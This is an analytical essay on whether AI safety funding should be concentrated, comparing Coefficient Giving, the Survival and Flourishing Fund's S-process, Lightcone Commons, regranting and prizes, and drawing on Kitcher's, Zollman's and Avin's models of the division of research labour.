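Having more donors doesn't automatically produce more independent thinking if they copy one another. But concentration itself may cause some of that copying, if small donors follow the largest funder because it knows the most. Even donors who all agree give the field some protection against losing its funding, provided they don't all go bankrupt or leave at the same time.

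### The cost of a second opinion

Lewars concedes that building new funders would have drawbacks. Senior grantmakers are rare, so new foundations might poach them from existing ones. Grants would probably be worse at first, and several organisations would spend more on staff and coordination than one would, and some would accidentally fund the same budget twice. He also takes the unilateralist's curse seriously, but he expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks a small group that shares information would be safer than a lone funder with no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

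He also admits that new foundations might hire people with the same views, but he answers that there is plenty of talent outside the usual circles, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This argument is stronger for global health than for AI safety, because few aid professionals will know AI safety research, though some could still judge whether a team can run an organisation.

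A new funder therefore has to choose between experience and independence. Suppose Coefficient's errors have a variance of 1, and a second funder of equal size hires Coefficient's former staff. If the new funder's errors also have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with Coefficient's, the variance of the average is 0.9. If it hires outsiders instead, and their errors have a variance of 2 but no correlation with Coefficient's, the variance of the average is 0.75. The outsiders are worse judges on their own, but adding them reduces the combined error more. Former staff become the better choice once the outsiders' variance exceeds 2.6, and above 3, adding the outsiders is worse than having Coefficient alone.

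## The intermediate position: several expert funders and divided decisions

Coefficient Giving agrees with its critics that AI safety needs more funders. It published its reasons in October 2025, and several of them are similar to Lewars's. People who hold the intermediate position want to keep expert grantmakers but divide up the money, the decisions or both.

### Why the largest funder wants company

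Some of Coefficient Giving's reasons concern grants that its main donor, Good Ventures, can't or won't make. Good Ventures turns down some groups that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. In policy, the source of a group's money also affects who will listen to it. A right-of-centre group benefits from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source.

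Coefficient also admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had already been funding some of this research. In this case a second funder did act first, but AISTOF gave only about $15 million even in 2025, so it can't have filled much of the gap.

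Coefficient's boldest claim was that it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the last ones Good Ventures thinks worth making. This could be true even if Coefficient chooses very well. Suppose a marginal Good Ventures dollar does 1 unit of good. A policy group could do 2 units with each dollar, but it won't take more than half its income from Good Ventures. If an outside donor gives the group $1, it can accept another $1 from Good Ventures, and the two dollars together do 4 units of good. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something worth 1, so the outside dollar has added 3. If the group does *v* units with each dollar, each outside dollar adds 2*v* − 1. Coefficient's range of 2 to 5 corresponds to groups that do between 1.5 and 3 units per dollar, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

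The calculation assumes that the group would refuse the extra money from Good Ventures. If the group would accept that money when no other donor appeared, an outside donor's dollar mostly saves Good Ventures a dollar. The claim also predates the sharp rise in Coefficient's own spending and Good Ventures' greater openness to right-of-centre work, either of which could have changed the ratio.

Coefficient has an interest here too. It advises donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and it gains influence when they follow its advice. It also made both estimates in the ratio and didn't publish the calculation. But Coefficient told donors that its own marginal grants are several times worse than what they could fund, which is unflattering to Coefficient, and it also referred them to Longview and AISTOF, which advise donors independently.

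According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, the independent adviser Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 and helped build up research on digital sentience, one of the subjects Good Ventures had dropped the year before. Longview employs full-time specialists, as Coefficient does, so the field keeps that benefit of concentration. The field also gains a second organisation that can support work Coefficient's donor has turned down.

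### How the S-process works

A single donor can also divide the decisions, as Tallinn does through SFF. Its method is the S-process, short for "simulation process":

1. Each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant. The curve shows how much good another dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant already has.
2. Software gives each evaluator a notional budget and lets them take turns. At each turn, an evaluator's next $1,000 goes to whichever applicant now stands highest on that evaluator's curves, counting what the others have already given.
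3. The evaluators meet to discuss the results and revise their curves. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much good another dollar would do in each one's hands. The software turns these into real budgets, and the donor can make final adjustments.

Suppose there are two evaluators, Maria and Paul, and two applicants, a theory group and a testing laboratory. The table shows how much each evaluator values each successive $100,000.

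| | Maria: theory group | Maria: laboratory | Paul: theory group | Paul: laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Second $100,000 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Third $100,000 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The donor trusts them equally and gives each $200,000. To keep the example short, they take turns spending $100,000 at a time. Maria values the first $100,000 for the theory group at 9 and funds it, and Paul funds the laboratory. On her second turn, Maria values another $100,000 for the theory group at 7 and the laboratory's second $100,000 at 5, so she funds the theory group again. Paul funds the laboratory again, and each applicant receives $200,000 in total.

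If the two had to agree, Paul would block the theory group. If the donor averaged their curves, the theory group's first $100,000 would be worth 4.5 and the laboratory's fourth would be worth 5, so the laboratory would get all $400,000. The S-process funds the theory group because Maria is willing to spend her own budget on it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that every evaluator is excited to fund.

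The donor can still limit Maria's influence. If the donor gives her $100,000 and Paul $300,000, the theory group gets $100,000 and the laboratory gets $300,000.

This works like the venture capital rule that lets any one partner approve a deal, except that an evaluator who backs a project has less money left for others. That should discourage evaluators from backing projects casually, but it does much less to prevent the unilateralist's curse, because a harmful project may be cheap. If twelve evaluators each approved anything they rated above zero, at least one would back a project worth −1 in the earlier model 87% of the time. Limited budgets lower that figure, as does discussion if it changes the optimist's mind, but the main safeguard is the donor's power to adjust the final grants.

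### SFF's 2025 round

SFF expected to recommend $10–20 million in 2025 and ended up recommending $34.33 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had six evaluators in its main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness, which consider how AI might affect liberty and the distribution of power. It also added an imaginary evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone else's. These are some of the results:

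| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

About a third of the recommended grants got all their money from one track. The average evaluator controlled only about a tenth of the total, but it provided most of the money for FAR AI, a safety research group. You'd expect this for a group that many people rate fairly highly.

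The zeros make the evaluators look more divided than they probably were. An evaluator who likes a project won't give it money once others have given it enough, so a zero can mean "already funded" as well as "not worth funding".

Tallinn's trust in particular evaluators mattered a great deal. SFF had expected the freedom track to recommend $2–4 million, but its three evaluators recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six in the main track. That was about $4.7 million per evaluator, compared with $2.5 million in the main track and $0.6 million in the fairness track. The S-process keeps expert discretion and a joint plan for the money, and applicants don't have to convince one particular programme officer, but they could still lose their funding if the donor withdraws.

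SFF tries to reduce that dependence with matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money from others. These made up about 28% of the 2025 recommendations. They give grantees a reason to find more donors, but a group with no other supporters may get much less than the recommended amount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected each of its 2026 rounds to take six to eight months, so it also relies on faster "speculation grants", which about forty people can each approve alone. By the fund's count, the budgets for these grants total around $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. If the evaluators in the next round think highly of a grant, the person who made it gets the money back to grant again, and sometimes more.

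That gives people quick feedback on their choices, which is rare in hits-based giving. But the feedback is other evaluators' opinions, so it may teach people to predict what their colleagues like. Speculation grants are also the normal way into the main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. So an unusual project has to find one supporter to get in and then another to win more money.

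### What the evaluators complain about

Some of the sharpest criticism of SFF comes from people who have worked for it. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that roughly $1 million depended on his decisions alone and that he had well over 100 applications to consider. He read most of them only once, and he rarely had time for more than a 30- to 60-minute call about even the promising ones. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an achievement himself. He admits that this favours insiders and that his efforts to correct for it probably weren't enough. With so little time per application, the choice between two projects near the cut-off may not be much better than chance.

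Applicants also learned to game the process. After his first round in 2021, Zvi had written that it rewarded people for asking for a lot of money and telling a tidy story with reputable names in it. In 2024 he saw many applications like that, and he marked down the ones whose requests looked inflated. A software change helped by letting evaluators indicate that a group's first $100,000 was extremely valuable and the rest worth little, which the old curves had made difficult.

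The tracks also caused problems. SFF put him in the freedom track, where he could compare notes with only two other evaluators. This may have made their views more independent of the rest, but people in different tracks repeated each other's work.

An evaluator in the 2026 round, whom commenters call Zach, is harsher. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), he calls the basic idea attractive and the execution bad. He objects that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next and that evaluators lack information that professional grantmakers have. Evaluators can also misunderstand their own curves. One experienced evaluator's curves gave no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and the evaluator changed some of them after Zach objected. Zach guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Another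 evaluator from the round endorsed the whole post.

Ethan, who runs SFF, corrected several details in reply. He wrote that evaluators did divide up the proposals and had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200, and that speculation grants worth more than $8 million had gone through in April and May. He didn't dispute the lack of institutional memory, which is the most important complaint for the argument about concentration. Coefficient's main claim to better judgment is that its staff have followed the same people for years, and SFF gives up much of that by using part-time evaluators. A small permanent staff could keep records and share them with every evaluator, but the evaluators would then start from the same information and might more often make the same mistakes as each other.

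### Several donors on one platform

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process software, launched *Lightcone Commons* to let many donors use a similar method. It fixes some of the problems that SFF's evaluators describe. Evaluators on the new platform don't have to look at every application, and their work carries over from one round to the next. Habryka plans a round every three months.

Donors can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators to follow, or bring evaluators of their own. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $1 million to give and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would go up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the smaller donor pays $25,000 and the larger one pays $75,000. The larger donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

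This prevents the double funding and the waiting game that GiveWell described, at least if donors are honest. A donor could still hide an interest in a popular project and let the others pay for it. By default, all participants can see the evaluators' rankings, which makes this easier to spot.

A donor can give someone a budget to fund urgent projects immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next funding round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into their budget. If the round rejects the project, it keeps the $10,000 and the budget is not repaid.

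Although there are several donors, two of them tentatively pledged most of the money for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, together roughly 60% of the total of about $24 million. But Tallinn would give his share only if other donors put in $10 million, which is a good way for a large donor to attract others.

Habryka also refuses to let any donor or evaluator block another's grant. This removes the single gatekeeper but brings back the unilateralist's curse. Critics can argue with an evaluator before the money goes out, and Habryka can decline to process a grant through his own nonprofit, but a determined donor can still send the money directly.

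Other decisions remain fairly centralized. Habryka picks the evaluators unless a donor brings one, and his staff rate each application before the evaluators see it. A commenter asked whether those ratings would influence who gets funded. They easily could if evaluators are as short of time as they were at SFF.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million gets $40,000. One evaluator explains in *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026) that the fee also pays for research they commission from others. This is a sensible way to buy more expertise without building a foundation. But evaluators earn more when donors like their views, and donors may not be able to tell a good evaluator from a persuasive one.

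Running a process like this is fairly expensive. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier attempt by the same team, paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of staff time, according to a comment in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*. The recommended grants totaled $9.62 million, so the evaluators' fees were only about 1% of that amount. A small donor would find it harder to provide the staff time, which is the best argument for sharing one platform.

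### Regrantors and quick funds

Regranting needs much less administration, since regrantors don't have to convince a committee. The average grant by Manifund's regrantors has been about $15,000, which suits a few months of work by someone the regrantor already knows. A large foundation would struggle to investigate many requests of that size.

Regranting keeps the advantage of local knowledge that concentrated funding offers, since a researcher may know that a student is exceptional long before the student has a record that a foundation could check. Applicants also don't have to wait for a central office to reach their proposals. But regrantors tend to fund people they know, so a programme whose regrantors all belong to the same circle may leave the same outsiders unfunded. The programme also depends on its donor. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, for example, lost their source of funding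 when FTX collapsed.

AISTOF has nearly the opposite structure, with one manager spending several donors' money. The manager can decide quickly and build up knowledge of the field. The fund would probably survive the loss of one donor, but it would have more trouble replacing the manager. Because its donors all rely on one person's judgment, the fund adds a different view to the field only if that person disagrees with Coefficient. AISTOF's early support for technical research suggests that this disagreement has occurred at least once.

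### Paying for results

Unlike all these designs, a prize doesn't require anyone to decide in advance who is likely to succeed. In 1996 the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million before SpaceShipOne won in 2004.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or isn't available to the people who need it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers would get the money only for vaccines that met a published standard, and three vaccines had qualified by 2020.

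Both methods keep one advantage of a large funder, its credible promise to pay. They also make the funder less likely to overlook good work, because a stranger with an unfashionable approach can win. But the funder still chooses the target, and AI safety often lacks a good one.

Suppose a funder offers $50 million for a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users. The judges would need systems they know are deceptive, so they would probably train some. A method could catch every one of these and still miss a system that had learned to deceive in some other way. Researchers who think the trained examples are realistic would accept the result, and others would say the winner had solved the wrong problem. In a preparadigmatic field, whoever writes the rules has to take a side in that dispute before the contest begins, while a grantmaker who backs several schools of thought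 can postpone that choice.

The X Prize also drew on money that AI safety research might not attract. Each team spent an average of nearly $4 million for a 1-in-26 chance at $10 million, worth less than $400,000. The teams must also have wanted something else, such as publicity or a future business in space travel. A company that builds auditing software might take a similar gamble, but an alignment theorist has no product to sell afterwards and may not be able to work unpaid for three years.

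Prizes should therefore work best where people in the field already agree on what they want. A funder could offer prizes for independent reproductions of important experiments or for hardware that survives a specified set of attacks. Such prizes are useful, but they leave out the speculative research for which supporters of concentration most want expert judgment.

Funders could instead wait and reward work that has turned out to be valuable. They wouldn't need to define success in advance, and researchers could choose their own problems. Zvi mentions this as a possible answer to the shortage of risk-taking among SFF applicants, but says funders have shown little enthusiasm for doing it on the necessary scale. Researchers would also need money to live on until the reward came, so an investor or an ordinary grantmaker would still have to bet on them first.

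## What models of the division of cognitive labour imply

Supporters of concentrated grantmaking expect a funder who can see the whole field to distribute researchers across approaches better than the researchers would themselves. Philosophers of science call this distribution the division of cognitive labour, and they have built simple mathematical models of it since 1990. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin points out that the earlier models let scientists choose their own projects and leave out the funder, so anyone who uses them to argue about grantmaking has to add the funder by analogy.

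### Kitcher's planner

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts from a puzzle about chemistry. Suppose that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 raises the probability of his new chemistry from 0.49 to 0.51 and lowers that of the older phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch to Lavoisier's theory at once. Each has reasoned well, but nobody is left working on the phlogiston theory, which is almost as likely to be true.

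Kitcher asked what a "philosopher-monarch" would do instead. This ruler controls every scientist and never misjudges the merits of a theory. The answer is easiest to see with two rival methods for solving one problem, such as finding the structure of a molecule. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, and assume that they can't both succeed. If *n* of the *N* researchers use the first method, then

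chance of success = *p*₁(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)) + *p*₂(1 − *e*^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)))

Here *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. The first person on a method adds the most, and each later one adds less. The planner should keep moving people until one more would add the same amount to either method, which happens when *p*₁*e*^(−*kn*) equals *p*₂*e*^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)). Solving for *n* gives

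*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Two equally promising methods get half the researchers each, and a more promising method gets somewhat more than half. The planner should divide the community whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. So dividing makes more sense when there are many researchers, when effort quickly raises a method's chance of success, or when the methods are similarly promising.

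Kitcher thought some real communities had benefited from a stubborn minority. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be large enough to move the continents. Kitcher thought this helped geology, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

### Ten researchers and two methods

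Suppose there are ten researchers and two methods, exactly one of which is right. The first method has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the second 0.4. If a method is right, each person using it has an independent 50% chance of making it work, so the probability that at least one of *n* people succeeds is 1 − 0.5^*n*. This is Kitcher's formula with *k* = ln 2, or about 0.69.

If all ten people use the favourite method, the chance of success is 0.60. Adding more people would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the method is wrong. If five use each method, the chance is 0.97. Kitcher's formula assigns 5.3 people to the favourite, and five is the best whole number. Even if the odds were 80 to 20, the planner should put four people on the less likely method.

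The planner doesn't have to know the odds very well. Suppose it wrongly gives the second method a 2% chance, a twentieth of the true figure. The formula now gives 7.8 people for the first method, so the planner assigns eight people to the first and two to the second. Compared with using the correct odds, this lowers the real chance of success by seven percentage points, to about 0.90. Ignoring the second method completely lowers it by 37 points, to 0.60.

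A planner has this protection if they consider what one more person would add to each method. With the mistaken 2% estimate, the planner expects a second person on the unlikely method to add 0.5 points to the chance of success and a ninth person on the favourite to add only 0.2. A funder who gave all the money to the better method would have a 0.60 chance of success, even with the correct odds.

But this example favours dividing people between methods, because a couple of people can achieve a lot. The next table keeps the true odds at 60 to 40 and changes how results depend on the number of people working on a method. In the middle column, each person on the right method has a 10% chance of making it work instead of 50%. The last column uses another of Kitcher's formulas, in which progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of people. For illustration, I assume there that a method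 needs all ten people to reach its full potential.

| Researchers on the favourite and on the other method | A few people achieve a lot | Each person adds a little | A method needs all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

When each person adds only a little, how people are divided makes almost no difference. A planner with the mistaken 2% estimate would then put everyone on the favourite method, but would lose only about three points. When a method needs all ten people, dividing them is a mistake.

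Kitcher's model of rival theories, as opposed to methods, also puts a price on dividing. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that each theory is true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses *u*₁. If it divides and one theory overcomes its problems while the other doesn't, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. With *p* as the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems, dividing is better when

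*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁

At odds of 60 to 40, the right-hand side is 0.2*u*₁. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, the left-hand side is 0.25*u*₁, so dividing is slightly better. At 70 to 30, dividing is clearly worse. Acting at once becomes more attractive as *u*₁ grows relative to *u*₂, and *u*₁ may be relatively large in a field with little time.

### Competition for credit

Kitcher thought scientists could divide their work among different methods without a central authority assigning it. He compared a community of pure truth-seekers, who all choose the method most likely to work, with one of "ruthless egoists", who want a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so egoists find a crowded method less attractive.

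In the earlier example of ten researchers with 50% chances, each has about a 6% chance of the prize if all of them use the favourite. Someone who leaves for the other method has a 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, chance. Others follow until nobody gains by moving, which happens when about *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) people are using the favourite. Here, six use the favourite and four use the other method. The chance that someone succeeds is then 0.97, almost exactly the best a planner could achieve.

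Michael Strevens developed this idea further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under this rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and a close second gets very little. Strevens explains the rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. If he is right, scientists' ambition already produces some of the allocation that a planner would aim for.

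The LessWrong post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* questions whether truth-seekers need this help, suggesting that scientists facing odds of 51 to 49 would suspend judgement and explore both theories. That seems right for a near tie, but less obvious at 80 to 20, where the second method should still get four people out of ten. A chemist replied that rival theories often lead to the same experiments, since both sides want results that would distinguish between the theories. Where that is true, how researchers divide themselves matters much less.

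Competition does badly when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose all ten researchers give the second method a 2% chance. Someone who switched to it would expect a 1% chance of the prize, against nearly 10% for staying, so nobody switches and the community gets 0.60. A planner with the same mistaken belief gets 0.90. In this example, a researcher seeking the prize will be the first to try the second method only if they give it more than about a 17% chance, while a planner will assign someone to it at anything above about 0.2%. The thresholds differ because the tenth person on the favourite adds almost nothing to the community's chance of success but still gets a tenth of the chance at the prize.

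The planner's advantage therefore depends on the researchers thinking alike. If two of the ten believed in the second method, they would choose it themselves and the community would reach 0.90 without a planner.

Competition can also keep everyone on one method when the alternative needs a critical mass. Suppose there are 100 researchers, the odds are still 60 to 40, and each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential. If everyone starts on the favourite, a researcher who switches alone would have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, against 0.6% for staying. But if six people switch together, each has a slightly better chance than before, and others then have a reason to follow. The community ends up with 60 people on one method and 40 on the other, enough for both to reach their full potential.

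Kitcher's remedy was a little "local autocracy", in which the head of a laboratory can move a whole group at once. A grantmaker who recruits a founder and pays for a team does something similar. This is probably the closest match between Kitcher's model and active grantmaking, but any funder who can pay for six people can do the same.

Competition for credit is likely to work less well in AI safety than in Kitcher's chemistry, for two reasons. First, he assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer, which isn't true in a preparadigmatic field. Second, the prize that matters most to many researchers is probably the next grant. Funders award grants before anyone knows which method is right, so they reward work they believe in. If one funder awards most of the grants and gives the second method a 2% chance, ambitious researchers have a good reason to avoid that method even if they privately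 give it a 40% chance.

### Learning from neighbours

In Kitcher's models, everyone knows the odds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman looked at how researchers form their beliefs. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They initially put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two, C and D, think it worth trying.

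Both get unlucky results that count mildly against the new treatment. Each result had a 40% chance if the treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. After all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again and they never discover their mistake. The chance of both results being unlucky is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have carried on testing.

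Zollman used computer simulations to test whether this happens more generally, with a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, researchers use the option they think is better, then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the people they are linked to. The old option has a known success rate, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one, and learning stops if everyone goes back to the old option.

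He compared three networks. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 simulations at each size, the cycle found the better option most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

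He then tried every possible network of six people. The networks' success rates ranged from a little over 80% to a little under 90%, and some of the more reliable ones took several times as long to succeed. Unlucky results spread quickly through a dense network. When only one person was still testing the new option, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

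Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, argues that communities need some disagreement to last for a while. His illustration, research on stomach ulcers, may be a real case. According to Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, an influential but flawed study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Those researchers then settled on acid as the cause of ulcers, and the bacterial theory recovered only with work published in 1983. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, someone might have tested the bacterial theory sooner.

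Disagreement can also last too long. Zollman found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could keep researchers working on both options, but with both conditions, the researchers never agreed. A field therefore gains little from its diversity if its researchers are stubborn and rarely read each other's work.

### The limits of Zollman's result

Zollman's original simulations made it very hard to tell which option was better, because the old one worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that sparse networks usually had no advantage over dense ones.

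The cycle's lead over the complete network was less than two percentage points when ten researchers each ran 1,000 trials a round and the new option worked 51% of the time. The lead disappeared when the new option worked 52.5% of the time or more. It grew when researchers collected less data in each round, because small samples are more likely to mislead.

The size of the community also matters. With 100 members, even at Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

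So the effect needs a small community, scarce data and options that are hard to tell apart. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used a different kind of model and also found that diversity helps only when problems are difficult enough. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor cite one in which fully connected groups of six failed to discover the most advanced technologies, and another in which poorly connected groups did worse in general. Zollman (2025) himself now says the overall lesson is that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief.

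Rosenstock and colleagues don't think hiding data is a good remedy, even when the effect is real, because it withholds information just when information is scarce. They prefer researchers who keep testing both options, or a rule against abandoning an option without enough evidence.

Another of their simulations shows why this works. Its eight researchers sometimes tried the option they thought was worse. The cycle performed better than the complete network when they did so 5% of the time, but worse when they did so 35% of the time. A community can therefore benefit from sharing everything if it makes sure that somebody keeps exploring.

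### Planner or bottleneck?

A dominant funder could act as Kitcher's planner and keep some people on approaches that look unlikely to work, or it could spread one mistaken judgement to everybody. We can't determine from the models which is more likely, because they describe researchers and applying them to funders is an inference.

The comparison between the funder and the person at the centre of Zollman's wheel is weaker than it looks, because among the six-person networks, failure was predicted by the total number of links, not by how unequally people shared them. A funder that passes on results to grantees who already read each other's papers adds few links.

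Concentrated funding is a more serious concern. Suppose one funder pays for all the tests in the example of the four medical researchers. It starts with a 51% estimate and lowers it to 32% after seeing both bad results. If it funds only the treatment it thinks is more likely to be better, it stops paying for the new one. Hiding C's result from D wouldn't help, because D, despite a 56% estimate, can't pay for another trial. With several funders, trials of the new treatment might continue if just one of them stayed convinced.

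The same funder could also keep D's trial going because nobody else is testing the treatment. Wu and O'Connor recommend roughly this for public funding bodies. They would give most of the money to the most promising theories, always reserve smaller amounts for less promising ones, and use long grants to protect laboratories that already work on the less promising theories. They add that this is easier to coordinate in fields with one or a few central funders. In other fields, the funders would have to agree among themselves.

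They also recognise the main difficulty, which is that experts often disagree about which theories are promising. As the ten-researcher example showed, a planner can be wrong about the odds and still do well, but it has to know the options. In a young field, nobody has a complete list of them. Two groups may use different names for the same approach, or a funder may treat five versions of one idea as five separate ideas.

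Several features of AI safety favour the planner. Many of its researchers come through the same training programmes and read the same work, so they may well share mistakes that competition for credit wouldn't correct. Some approaches may need a large team before they produce anything. A dominant funder is also well placed to spot approaches nobody is working on.

The bottleneck is also more likely because it is hard to tell whether one approach to alignment is working better than another, and because the most speculative approaches have only a few researchers and little data. Those are the conditions under which Rosenstock and colleagues still found Zollman's effect. The danger is probably smaller for experiments on existing models. If Coefficient is right that more capable models have made such experiments easier, the researchers running them should recover more easily from a misleading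 result. Safety teams at AI companies also do some of this work without philanthropic money, so a philanthropic funder alone can't shut it down.

Nobody has measured how quickly alignment research responds to extra people, or how likely any approach is to succeed. The two-method example can still show what a modest amount of outside money might do. Suppose a dominant funder pays seven of the ten researchers, about Coefficient's share of the giving in Manifund's count, and puts them all on the favourite method because it has never considered the alternative. If the other three work on the second method, the chance of success is 0.95. If each of the three picks a method by tossing a coin, the chance is 0.83 on average. If all three follow the dominant funder and work on the favourite, it is 0.60, the same as if that funder had paid for everyone.

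## What simulations of a central funder show

In the example of ten researchers and two methods, everyone knew the options. A grantmaker in a young field has to discover the options as proposals arrive, and will find some much easier to judge than others. Avin built a computer simulation of a funder in this position.

### A map of possible projects

Avin adapted a model that the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published in 2009. The model represents a research topic as an epistemic landscape, a map on which each square is a possible project. Neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of what that project would discover.

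In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, "follower" researchers moved towards the best results others had found, while "mavericks" looked for squares on the map that nobody had tried. A community of only followers did much worse than one that included mavericks. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) reports that later critics found problems in the model and its programming that make these results less reliable.

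In Avin's version, all researchers behave the same way, and differences in results come from the funder. Each grant lasts two to seven years, and each simulation covers fifty. When a grant ends, the researcher proposes the most valuable project on or next to their current square of the map. Newcomers propose projects at random places on the map. About one applicant in five gets a grant, and the rest leave the field.

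The value of projects also changes as researchers make discoveries:

1. A finished project is worth nothing to anyone who repeats it.
2. A major discovery makes similar projects less valuable, because they are no longer so new.
3. A major discovery also creates a new hill somewhere on the map, which represents a new line of research.

Avin compared four rules for choosing among the applicants, then added a fifth, called triage.

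| Rule | What the funder does |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Funds the most valuable proposals anywhere on the map |
| Best visible | Rejects proposals too far from past or present projects, then funds the most valuable of the rest |
| Lottery | Draws proposals at random |
| No newcomers | Keeps funding the original researchers |
| Triage | Makes half its grants by the "best visible" rule and draws the other half from proposals it can't see |

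No real funder has perfect knowledge, so that rule is only a benchmark. "Best visible" represents selection by expert reviewers. It favors them by assuming that the funder knows everything any researcher has learned and never misjudges a project it can see.

A single round of grants shows why a funder might choose proposals it can't judge. Suppose it can fund four proposals and receives ten familiar ones, worth 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and ten unfamiliar ones, worth *x* on average. "Best visible" funds the top four familiar proposals, worth 18 in total. A lottery among all twenty funds proposals worth 6 + 2*x* in total on average. Triage funds the two best familiar proposals and two random unfamiliar ones, worth 10 + 2*x* in total on average.

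Triage therefore beats "best visible" when *x* is above 4, and the lottery beats it when *x* is above 6. For triage to be worthwhile, unfamiliar proposals only have to be better on average than the weakest familiar proposals the funder would otherwise fund, not better than familiar proposals in general. This condition is more likely to hold as researchers use up the best projects in familiar areas.

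### When the lottery wins

Perfect knowledge did best when the only change in value was that finished projects became worthless. With all three changes and a large map, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect knowledge. One likely reason is that a project's value can change between when the funder chooses it and when the researcher finishes, and even a funder that sees the whole current map can't predict where new hills will appear.

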